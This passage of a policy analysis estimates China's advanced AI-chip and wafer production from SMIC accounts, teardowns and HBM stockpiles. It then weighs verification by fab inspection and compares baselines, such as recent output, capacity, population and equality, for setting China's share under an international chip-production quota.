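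Machine counts can be too high because SMIC cannot yet use everything it has bought. Zhao Haijun told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might still lack the supporting equipment needed to form production lines that year. Import records can also give too low a count because they leave out machines built in China. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment's claim that its scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on leading Chinese chipmakers' production lines. These appear to be older "dry" scanners, which could handle a wafer's coarser layers and free the better machines for the finest ones.

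SMIC's accounts provide the most reliable numbers available, but they combine output from every process. James reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company shipped 2.9 million wafers, counted in 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents, and ran at 93.7 percent of capacity. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is about 1.29 million 300 mm wafers, or 430,000 a month. Advanced output of 20,000 wafers a month would be about 5 percent of that total, and 45,000 would be about 10 percent.

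SMIC's revenue, $3.01 billion that quarter, allows a rough check on these estimates. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, 45,000 advanced wafers a month would account for 45 percent of it, and 20,000 a month for 20 percent. The lower figure, or at least an output well below capacity, seems more likely. It would be surprising if a tenth of SMIC's wafers brought in nearly half its revenue when Zhao attributed the quarter's growth mostly to power-management chips, optical components and other parts used alongside AI processors. This result depends on the wafer price, however, which SMIC does not publish. Industry sources cited by the Financial Times put its 5 nm and 7 nm prices 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, but a state-backed company may give its most important customers better terms.

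Interviews with industry insiders can reveal plans that don't appear in company accounts, but a source may know what managers intend better than what the production line achieves. The 50,000 wafers in the CSIS report were a target for the end of 2025, and a year later Nikkei's sources put current production at less than half of that.

Figures also change as one publication repeats another. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would have only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000 finished chips for 2025 and enough Chinese memory for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier estimate, or the 2026 figure may have been reported as the 2025 one.

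Teardowns give the firmest evidence on what a chip is and who made its parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found TSMC logic dies and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Ahmad and Wagner opened Huawei phones with the Kirin 9030 and found Samsung memory in one model and both Samsung and CXMT memory in another. They could date a CXMT package to the 45th week of 2025.

But a teardown of one chip gives almost no information about quantities, and the phones show how a single sample can mislead when a company has two suppliers. Even if ten randomly chosen 910Cs all contained TSMC dies, SMIC could still have supplied up to about a quarter of all 910Cs, at a 95 percent confidence level. Analysts also open whatever chips they can buy, which are not a random sample.

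Epoch AI's memory-based estimate depends on how much of the foreign stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks was left for 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile went to Huawei, then subtracts the memory used in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. These chips used 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if packaging ruined one in five. With those losses, Huawei would have 2.8 million stacks left, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same loss rate.

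This estimate is sensitive because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 90 percent of the stockpile, it would have enough left for 410,000 chips, but with 70 percent it would have enough for only 150,000. James reports that Huawei aims to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, compared with 430,000 in Epoch AI's model, which includes smuggled memory. The extra chips would need about 1.7 million more memory stacks, so either Huawei has more foreign memory than the model includes or it will miss its target.

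Customers' orders are another way to check production estimates. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so either DeepSeek will receive many of them after 2026 or the estimate is low. The article also reports that Huawei raised the chip's price by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. The price increase confirms that Huawei cannot meet demand, but it doesn't show whether memory or logic is the constraint.

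### Different objects and real disagreements

The UBS figures could be either China's total capacity or yearly additions to it. Tom's Hardware takes 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month as China's existing capacity at 28 nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce far less. But UBS wrote of "capacity expansion". If the numbers are additions, Chinese fabs added 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and will add 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, for a two-year total of 80,000 to 110,000. A similar addition in 2027 would reach the target of 150,000 to 160,000. If they are totals, China would have to add about 100,000 in 2027 alone. The first reading is more believable, and under it the UBS note does not support the inference about SMIC.

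The UBS note also covers companies other than SMIC. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes, old and new. That is less than the UBS figure for that year, so other companies must account for some of the expansion, and a broad definition of "advanced" may account for more.

The gap between Patel and colleagues' figure and that of Nikkei's sources is harder to explain. SMIC's accounts suggest that the two are unlikely both to be right, even though one is for SMIC's capacity and the other is for national output. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent utilisation in the second quarter of 2026, so it could have processed about 29,000 more 300 mm wafers a month. If its advanced lines could process 45,000 a month but processed fewer than 20,000, they alone would account for more than 25,000 of that unused capacity.

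This is barely possible, because demand for older chips was so strong that every other line may have been nearly full. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that Hua Hong ran at 102.8 percent of capacity in the same quarter. SMIC may also exclude lines it is still bringing into service from its published capacity. Otherwise, either SemiAnalysis has overestimated SMIC's working capacity or Nikkei's sources have underestimated its production. The revenue check suggests that SemiAnalysis is responsible for at least part of the error. A treaty's wafer baseline would be more than twice as high if it were taken from SemiAnalysis rather than Nikkei.

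Wafer estimates and chip estimates also differ because SMIC's advanced lines make phone processors as well as AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could switch some of its phone production to AI dies with fairly little harm, because TSMC can still make phone processors for Xiaomi and Oppo.

Estimates of Huawei's chip production also leave out chips from its rivals. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware takes this as a sign that Cambricon expects a larger allocation from SMIC.

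Hardly any production figures are public for the Huawei-linked fabs. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that fabs they believe Huawei owns and operates could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware writes that Huawei's dedicated plants could exceed SMIC's comparable lines, but only once they are fully operational. Nikkei's sources describe much smaller operations, with PengXinWei, in southern China, serving as a base for research and pilot production and Dongguan Guangmao still aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. These accounts are consistent if the Huawei-linked plants have large buildings and many machines but little output so far. In that case, the plants would add a lot to a baseline set on capacity but very little to one set on output.

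The official targets are of limited use as forecasts. An increase from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 would be twice the capacity SMIC planned to add in 2026 for all kinds of chips. Another 500,000 a month by 2030 would be more than SMIC now ships in total. For comparison, heise online puts TSMC's output across all its processes at about 1.3 million wafers a month. Nikkei's own report expresses doubt that China can obtain the equipment. The targets would still matter in a negotiation, because Beijing could cite them as growth it had planned before anyone proposed a limit.

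### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Many of the chips counted as Chinese production in these estimates contain logic made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Huawei got its TSMC dies by using two little-known Chinese chip designers, Sophgo and PowerAir, as proxies, according to Rhodium Group. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo.

Government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The difference of about 900,000 dies is enough for 450,000 Ascend 910Cs, at two dies each and before packaging losses. That is more than twice the official American estimate of China's output in 2025. SMIC would have needed about 121,000 wafers to make 2.9 million such dies at a 30 percent yield, or about 10,000 wafers a month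 for a year.

TSMC may have supplied nearly all the dies in Huawei's AI chips of 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs with a single die. For 2025 they count 653,000 of the two-die 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends. If those others also had one die each, the two years' chips contained 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. If that rate applied to every chip, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies, about the size of its stock of TSMC dies.

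McGuire suspects that this is close to what happened. He notes that the Ascend 950 is less powerful on paper than the older 910C, and suggests that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC. The drop in performance is weak evidence that none did. Epoch AI explains it by Huawei choosing smaller dies to get acceptable yields from SMIC, and Huawei could have received some large dies from SMIC before deciding that the yields on them were too low.

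Patel and colleagues believe the opposite about SMIC. They forecast that it would make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025. If that figure and the estimate of the TSMC stock are both right, Huawei ended 2025 with 2.4 to 2.8 million dies unused for lack of memory. If McGuire is right, it had almost none. This disagreement matters more for a baseline than any other among the estimates, because it affects both how much SMIC had shown it could make and how large a stock China would bring into an agreement.

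The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC explain most of the gap between the official figure of 200,000 chips and the other estimates. Rhodium Group attributes the higher projections to these dies. If the American officials were counting only what China could make at home, their figure of 200,000 and estimates of 700,000 or more finished chips could both be right. Patel and colleagues would still disagree, since 200,000 910Cs would need only 400,000 dies, less than a sixth of the number they attribute to SMIC.

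Foreign memory raised China's apparent output further. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks. China had no comparable domestic supply in 2025, so almost every HBM-equipped Ascend chip made that year depended on a stockpile China could not legally replace.

The estimates depend heavily on memory. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every logic die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. A baseline measured in logic dies could therefore be about 17 times as large as one measured in finished chips. At a 30 percent yield, the higher figure would take about 35,000 wafers a month, more than half of their forecast for SMIC's advanced capacity, so it represents what SMIC could make if it gave Huawei priority over all its other customers.

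Chinese output may also benefit from foreign help that is less visible. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data-centre processors, which would leave more of SMIC's lines free for Ascends. A baseline should not depend on this belief. If it is correct, better enforcement would reduce SMIC's AI output, and output measured before then would overstate what China can produce on its own.

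### What a declaration and inspections could settle

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to establish a starting count of AI chips. Governments report what they have, inspectors check the reports on site or monitor the fabs, and the counted chips stay under watch. The same steps would work for wafers. Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which they think can test claims about chip production.

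So far, proposals for AI agreements have rarely combined caps on chip production with fab inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, three include fab inspections, and two include production caps, one of them the draft by Scher and colleagues. By the paper's classification, neither proposal with a cap includes fab inspections as such, although tracking chips from the moment of fabrication would in practice require someone in the fab.

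Inspectors with access to SMIC's plants would quickly learn whether it processes 20,000 or 45,000 advanced wafers a month. A modern fab's control system records every batch of wafers at every step, because engineers need those records to run the line. Inspectors could compare these records with purchases of blank wafers and chemicals, and with the counters on the machines. They could also see which masks were in use, and therefore which products the line was making. To go undetected, false records would have to agree across many departments and suppliers.

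The parties would also have to agree on how to measure capacity, because a company can exceed its stated figure, as Hua Hong has by running at more than 100 percent utilisation. They would need to settle how many hours to assume a machine runs, how many exposures a wafer needs, and whether a scanner counts if the equipment it works with has not arrived. The last question already matters for SMIC, since Zhao has said that some of its machines are in that position.

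It is easier to rule out an undeclared fab than undeclared use of a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can run a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. Their argument rests partly on the industry's concentration in TSMC, ASML and three memory makers. That part applies less to China, whose production lines do not depend on TSMC or on EUV machines. A Chinese fab would still be hard to hide because of its size, and foreign analysts already track the construction of the Huawei-linked plants.

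What happens inside the plants is much less clear. A plant declared as a 28 nm fab may have scanners capable of 7 nm work, and the SiEn and Pensun case shows that a buyer's stated purpose may be unreliable. The best remedy is probably to account for equipment as well as wafers. Inspectors would list the controlled machines that foreign suppliers had sold to China and ask to see each one. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs. Machines made in China would be harder to account for because foreign suppliers have no record of them.

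Yield would remain uncertain even if inspectors had good access. The CSIS sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20 percent for fully functional chips, and the Financial Times's sources put it at less than a third. On a wafer with 80 large dies, a 20 percent yield gives 16 working dies and a 33 percent yield gives about 26. Inspectors could read the test results, but they would need a rule for counting dies that work only after the manufacturer switches off a faulty section. Test data are also among a foundry's most sensitive secrets. Any figure would soon be out of date, since SMIC's engineers are working to raise the yield.

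JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer at SMIC to the finished package. Similar processes at TSMC take about three months. If SMIC starts 7,000 Ascend wafers a month, about 56,000 are in production at any time. An agreement would have to say whether those wafers count toward the baseline, the first year's quota, or neither, and the longer production time makes this a bigger problem in China than elsewhere.

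The delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips also makes a growing producer look smaller than it is. If SMIC doubled its wafer starts over a year at a steady rate, the chips it finished in any month would come from wafers started when its rate was only 63 percent of the current one. China would therefore do better with a baseline measured in wafer starts than in finished chips, even if yields and memory were no problem.

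Where production lines make both AI chips and other chips, the parties would still disagree about how much China could make in future, even after settling what it had already made. Inspectors could establish that, for example, a fifth of the wafers in the baseline year were for AI, but that proportion reflects Huawei's and SMIC's choices in that year, and either company could change it within months. Even an accurate declaration of wafers by product would therefore be a poor guide to what China could make after the agreement began.

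Old stocks would be the hardest item to verify. Inspectors can audit a production line while it runs, but stockpiled dies are inert and were bought years ago, in some cases through a shell company. The entire TSMC stock of 2.9 million dies contains only about 1.5 cubic metres of silicon. TSMC's sales records, Samsung's shipping records and Huawei's own shipments would limit how large the remaining stock could be, but the range would stay wide, as the memory arithmetic has shown.

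Finished chips are somewhat easier to find, since they are useful only in large, powered installations. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular owner. It could attribute another 1.1 million to China but not to a company. They also observe that if inspectors track all new production, hidden stocks have to be found only once, at the start. China's quota would therefore depend heavily on the opening declaration, when each government has the most reason to misstate its figures.

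### Why a declaration might be too high or too low

A country that expects its quota to follow from its declared production has a reason to declare as much as possible. It may be able to raise the figure without lying. In the months before the count, it can install machines, start wafers for which it has no memory, and move phone production elsewhere so that more of its advanced lines are making AI chips. On the published figures, China's baseline would triple if it were set by SemiAnalysis's 2026 capacity instead of Nikkei's output. Firms would have a similar motive, because Beijing would presumably divide its quota among them, and a company that had declared a large line could ask for a large share.

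American policy already gives China some reason to make its chipmakers look strong. Rhodium Group describes a "sliding scale" approach, in which Washington allows the sale of better Nvidia chips as Huawei's own chips improve. Progress by Chinese chipmakers, or convincing reports of it, could therefore help Chinese AI companies get better American chips. If Washington instead tightened controls on the fabs that seemed most capable, China would have reason to understate their progress.

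Export controls are also China's main reason to underreport. Washington would learn from a full declaration of advanced lines which plants had received machines in violation of the controls, and probably through which intermediaries. If the negotiations then failed, the United States could still use the information to add the plants and their suppliers to its Entity List. Beijing would have to give up this secrecy before it knew its quota. It could also regard any undeclared capacity as insurance against the other side leaving the agreement.

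Whether China would gain from overstating or understating its yields depends on the unit of the quota. If the quota were set in wafers to allow a given number of chips, SMIC would gain from understating its yields, because it would then be allotted more wafers. It would gain from overstating them if the quota were set in working dies or H100-equivalents based on past wafer records, because its past output would look larger. Yields declared before the parties had chosen a unit would be more trustworthy, because neither side could be sure which error would help it.

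Any distortions in a Chinese declaration would most likely be an overstated capacity and an understated stockpile, rather than a false figure for wafers in production. Inspectors would most easily catch an exaggerated count of current wafers. Unused dies and memory are the hardest to find, and China has an incentive to leave them out because they would let it finish more chips than its quota assumed. Machines that exist but do not yet produce fall in between, because inspectors can see them but must rely on a convention to estimate how much they could make.

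## Ways to set China's starting share

Most quota systems base shares on some measured quantity, called a baseline. A producer's share is its baseline divided by the sum of all producers' baselines, and its allowance is that share of the agreed total. Cutting the total therefore shrinks every allowance by the same percentage. If negotiators used this method for AI chips, they would argue mostly about what the baseline should measure.

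Members of the oil exporters' group OPEC+ have argued for years over how to set the baselines for their quotas. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* reports that members whose capacity has grown, such as the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, press for higher quotas, while some African members' capacity has declined. Angola left in 2024 over its target. From 2027 the group plans to base quotas on each member's maximum sustainable production capacity, reassessed every year, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Every member's quota will be the same percentage of its capacity, according to the business newsletter Enterprise.

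*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses OPEC as one model for national quotas on AI chip production. Its example quota-holders are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The list omits China but includes the EU, which makes almost none of the leading AI chips. The paper would let governments adjust quotas for risk, demand, stockpiles and geopolitical stability, but it gives no rule for setting the initial quotas.

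### Recent output

A frozen share would be based on recent output, the baseline with the most evidence. By Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, Huawei makes 20 percent of the chips that it and Nvidia produce together, and 4 percent of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei makes at most 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The reference year also matters, and the best one for China depends on the unit. Huawei's share of the chips that it and Nvidia make rose from 15 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2026. But McGuire expects its share of their computing power to fall, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei can add volume. In his high scenario, Huawei makes 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Beijing would therefore want a late reference year for a quota in chips and an early one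 for a quota in H100-equivalents.

Washington might ask to count only chips that China made from its own parts, arguing that a treaty should give no credit for smuggled memory or for dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls. Of the 1.5 million Ascends, 990,000 could qualify, made up of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and the 240,000 950DTs that use Chinese HBM. Each is worth about 0.505 of an H100, so together they equal 0.50 million H100s, or 2.1 percent of the combined total when added to Nvidia's 23 million. Measured by number of chips, China's share under the same rule would be 14 percent.

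The 2.1 percent depends on the 950PR's memory being Chinese, which Epoch AI thinks possible but has not established. If the memory is foreign, only the 240,000 950DTs remain, and Huawei's share drops to 0.5 percent. A rule that excluded only chips with smuggled memory would leave Huawei with 3 percent, since Epoch AI's model implies that 80,000 of the 950DTs and about 150,000 of the 910Cs depend on smuggling.

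A domestic-parts test would be hard to defend if it applied only to China. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of the dies in Taiwan and South Korean companies supply most of the memory, so Nvidia's share under the same test would be close to zero. Washington could answer that the test should apply to blocs of cooperating countries, but then China would be the only party in a bloc by itself. SMIC also makes its "domestic" dies on Dutch scanners, so extending the test from parts to the machines that make them would leave China with almost nothing.

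Calculating China's share from Huawei and Nvidia alone overstates it by leaving out other American designers and understates it by leaving out other Chinese ones. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Huawei's share is 4.3 percent if only Nvidia is included with it, but 2.9 percent if all four American companies are. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, so leaving out the others understates China's share by about a fifth.

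If the American companies keep the same proportions in 2026, they will together produce about 34 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million for China. China's share would then be 3.1 percent, compared with 3.7 percent in the two-company calculation, so the two omissions largely cancel out when measured by computing power.

The omission matters more when the unit is chips, because the smaller Chinese designers sell many weaker ones. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite the research firm IDC's figures for AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei had 28 percent of the market, and Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19 percent, so Huawei supplied about 60 percent of the five companies' chips. If that held all year, the five would ship about 2.5 million chips, or 30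 percent of a total that includes Nvidia's, though counting Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips would lower the percentage again. Some of the five may also have had their chips made abroad.

TrendForce forecasts that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. IDC counted only 2 million in the first half, including Nvidia's, so TrendForce is probably using a broader definition. A baseline measured in chips would need a list of the models that count.

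### Capacity

A capacity baseline would divide China's capacity by world capacity at 7 nm and below. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, forecasts that world capacity will grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. SemiMedia (2025) reports that SEMI expected it to pass 1 million in 2026, and steady growth between the 2024 and 2028 figures gives about 1.1 million for that year. The SemiAnalysis forecast of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC would be 5 to 6 percent of that 2026 total. If SMIC's real capacity were closer to the output Nikkei's sources described, fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, the share would be under 2 percent.

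These percentages cover wafers for every product, including phone processors, and they change a lot depending on which wafers are counted. SEMI expects China to have the largest installed capacity of any region across all processes in 2026 and 2027, and SEMI (2023) forecast that it would hold a quarter of the world's 300 mm capacity in 2026. Beijing could ask for a boundary above 7 nm, arguing that some of its older lines are convertible, as the use of older scanners for 7 nm-class work suggests.

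Basing China's share on announced capacity would give it a larger share. The reported Chinese target of 100,000 wafers a month would be about 8 percent of world capacity in 2027. Another 500,000 by 2030 would bring China to between a quarter and a third, if SEMI's growth rate continued for two more years. The lower figure assumes that SEMI's trend includes none of the Chinese expansion. But announcing capacity takes little commitment, and every other producer would do it too once announcements earned quota. The parties could count only plants whose machines had been ordered and paid for, but suppliers may not be allowed to deliver the machines to China.

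OPEC+ has run into a similar problem. It planned to have DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy, assess the capacity of 19 of its 22 members. Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* reports that Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm. According to Middle East Online's *OPEC+ agrees to keep oil output unchanged*, the group would either hire another company for them or use their average output from August to October 2026. Average output is likely to be lower than capacity for a producer whose sales are restricted.

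China would face the same choice. A capacity audit would probably give it a larger baseline than its recent output would, but would expose any machines that had reached SMIC in breach of export controls. If Beijing refused the audit, the other parties would set its baseline from recent output.

### Demand, population and equality

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also draws on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on projected legitimate use. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is a share based on demand. McGuire writes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the export controls. More recent purchases point to a similar or higher figure. By IDC's count, Chinese customers bought 678,000 chips from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei in the first half of 2026. At that rate they would buy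 about a third of the two companies' output for the year, although IDC may count cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out.

Government policy shapes current demand at least as much as current output. Washington limits what Nvidia may sell in China, and Beijing requires companies to get approval before importing the chips that Washington allows. Outsiders also know little about which chips Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* presents estimates of chips held by Chinese customers, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its own database captured only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance, judged against an IDC estimate.

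Population and GDP are easier to measure. China has about 17 percent of the world's people and a similar share of world GDP at market exchange rates, or nearly a fifth after adjusting for price levels. If the United States and China were the only parties, China would get about 80 percent by population and 40 percent by GDP. Export controls hardly affect either measure, but neither has much to do with making chips. Under a population formula, India would get a slightly larger allowance than China, and Taiwan, where most AI dies are made, would get about 0.3 percent. TSMC would then have to make chips under other countries' allowances, so the agreement would have to let countries trade allowances or limit chip purchases instead of production.

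Equal shares would not require measuring past production. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the same AI training thresholds for every party. It cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited both the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests. An equal ceiling is easier to accept when both sides are already near it. If the United States and China split the 2026 total of 23.9 million H100-equivalents evenly, each would get 11.9 million. Nvidia would have to halve its output, while Huawei's allowance would be almost 14 times what it can make.

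Equality also requires agreement on whom China would equal. Counting chips by the designer's country makes Nvidia's output American. Counting them by the fab's location makes most of that output Taiwanese, so equality with the United States alone would be worth much less to China. Beijing would presumably ask for equality with the whole bloc that takes part in the controls. Taiwan would be an obstacle to that too, because Beijing would object to any table that listed the island as a separate producer or placed it in an American bloc.

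The table applies the baselines to 2026 where the figures allow it. The shares have different denominators, so they are a better guide to the range of possible claims than to the exact gap between any two. The row on memory controls comes from a calculation explained below.

| Baseline | What the example uses | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Recent output, in chips | Huawei and Nvidia, from Epoch AI | 20% |
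| Recent output, in computing power | The same two companies | 4% |
| Output from domestic parts, in computing power | 990,000 Ascend 950s against Nvidia | 2% |
| Installed capacity | 60,000 of 1.1 million wafers a month | 5–6% |
| Announced capacity for 2027 | 100,000 of 1.2 million wafers a month | 8% |
| Announced capacity for 2030 | 600,000 wafers a month, with SEMI's trend extended | 26–33% |
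| Output without the memory controls, in computing power | 5 million Ascend 910Cs against Nvidia | 15% |
| Demand | China's part of Nvidia's revenue before the controls | 20–25% |
| Population or GDP | World totals | about 17% |
| Equality | Two equal blocs | 50% |

Negotiators would probably combine several of these methods. For example, a formula that puts half the weight on computing power, a quarter on installed capacity and a quarter on population gives China about 7.5 percent. Negotiators would then argue over the weights instead of the baseline, which may be easier to settle because each side can point to a component it wanted.

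### Whether a baseline taken under export controls is unfair

A Chinese negotiator could object to recent output with an argument in three premises:

1. Export controls lowered China's output of AI chips.
2. Other parties to the quota imposed those controls.
3. A quota should not reward parties for restrictions they placed on another party.

If all three hold, the parties should not set China's share from what it produced while the controls were in force.

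There is good evidence that the export controls lowered the computing power China can make. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's deficit against Nvidia to the controls, which limit both the number of chips Huawei can make and the performance of each. McGuire, who wants the controls to stay, also attributes China's limited chipmaking largely to them. Neither source shows that they explain the whole deficit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have a twofold advantage in transistor density through 2030 because of better manufacturing. But it also attributes the gap per chip to the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power, and a company with unrestricted access to chipmaking machines could still be behind on those.

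The effect on the number of chips is harder to judge, because the controls also removed competition for Huawei. Huawei's shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, while Nvidia's fell 44 percent. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* claims that tighter controls accelerated China's efforts to build an industry that does not need American chips. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to claim this, but the shipments are consistent with it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by teaching engineers to use limited computing power efficiently, but this has little bearing on how many chips China makes. The first premise is therefore sound for computing power and doubtful for wafers or chips.

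The second premise is mostly true. The United States designed the controls and would be a party to any workable quota, and the Dutch and Japanese governments joined it in restricting equipment. Beijing also affected the result by restricting Nvidia imports, and SMIC chose to give much of its advanced capacity to phone processors, but those choices look minor next to the loss of EUV machines and foreign HBM. The comparison with oil strengthens the complaint, because the governments that sanction Russia, Iran and Venezuela are not members of OPEC+. In a chip quota, the country that imposed the restrictions would help negotiate the shares, and any share that China did not get would go to China's competitors.

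Defenders of a recent-output baseline can reject the third premise by arguing that the controls were lawful security measures. They can say that no country owes another its most sensitive machines, so a gap caused by refusing to sell them is not a wrong that a treaty must repair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield describing the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. On that view, a quota would formalise an existing policy.

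The strength of this reply depends on why Washington imposed the controls. McGuire says their goal is to maximise the American advantage in AI, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes it as slowing Chinese advances. Wanting to stay ahead is a weaker argument to put to a treaty partner than wanting to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. The reply also overlooks that the controls let China build any machine or fab it can, while a frozen share would require it to promise not to use them beyond a fixed amount. A right to refuse a sale does not by itself justify asking for that promise.

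A quota would also change the security case for the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability. Inspectors who tracked every new chip would provide much of both. The remaining worry would be military use, which a production limit does not prevent and Washington would still cite.

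Defenders can also reply that every quota starts from some history. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which benefits China because it first tested one in 1964. TSMC's lead rests partly on decades of government support, and nobody proposes to discount it for that reason. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a neutral baseline, because none exists. It is a less convincing defence of this particular baseline, because a party that would gain from it imposed the restrictions recently and could still lift them.

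If the parties corrected China's output for the effect of export controls, they should also correct it for evasion, which gave Huawei millions of dies and memory stacks that it could not have made or lawfully bought. Measured in chips, recent output already gives Huawei alone a share above China's share of world population, which it would be odd to call a penalty, but in H100-equivalents Huawei's share is 4 percent and China's complaint about the controls is serious. The argument therefore seems to justify a share above recent output if the quota counts computing power, but it does not establish how much above.

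### The share China might have had without the controls

A counterfactual baseline would estimate what China would have produced without restrictions. The estimate depends first on which controls it leaves out. The easiest case removes only the ban on foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast that with enough memory Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. At 0.8 H100-equivalents each, 5 million chips would equal 4 million H100s, or 15 percent of the combined Huawei and Nvidia total. Measured in wafers, China's share would be 61 percent, because at the yields assumed earlier those chips would take about 417,000 wafers a year, compared with 263,000 for Nvidia's.

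This case doesn't account for the HBM that memory makers would have had to take from other buyers to supply Huawei. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM supply in 2026. Some of Huawei's extra chips would therefore have replaced Nvidia's, and Nvidia's total would have been below 23 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 5 million chips also depends on SMIC giving priority to Huawei's AI dies.

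Estimating China's share without the equipment controls as well means guessing what SMIC would have done with EUV machines such as the one it ordered in 2018. Samsung and Intel have bought EUV machines for years, yet TSMC still makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips for AI, so access to the same tools would not have guaranteed SMIC a large share. But SMIC would have had Huawei as a customer and a government willing to pay for years of losses, a combination neither Samsung nor Intel quite had.

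China's share might fall if the counterfactual also removes the 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei wanted TSMC's dies enough to keep buying them through proxies, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Without any controls, Huawei might have designed far more chips and had nearly all of them made in Taiwan, while Nvidia kept much of the Chinese market. In that case, China's counterfactual share would be smaller than its actual share if the quota divided wafers by fab location, but larger if it divided chips by designer.

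The best evidence for narrowing the range is probably the record of refused licences and cancelled orders, since each undelivered machine corresponds to a number of wafers a month. An estimate based on this record would be too low where Chinese companies had stopped applying because they expected a refusal, and too high where they had ordered extra machines to stockpile. Investment plans and prospectuses from before 2019 would show what SMIC intended, but they predate the boom in AI chips.

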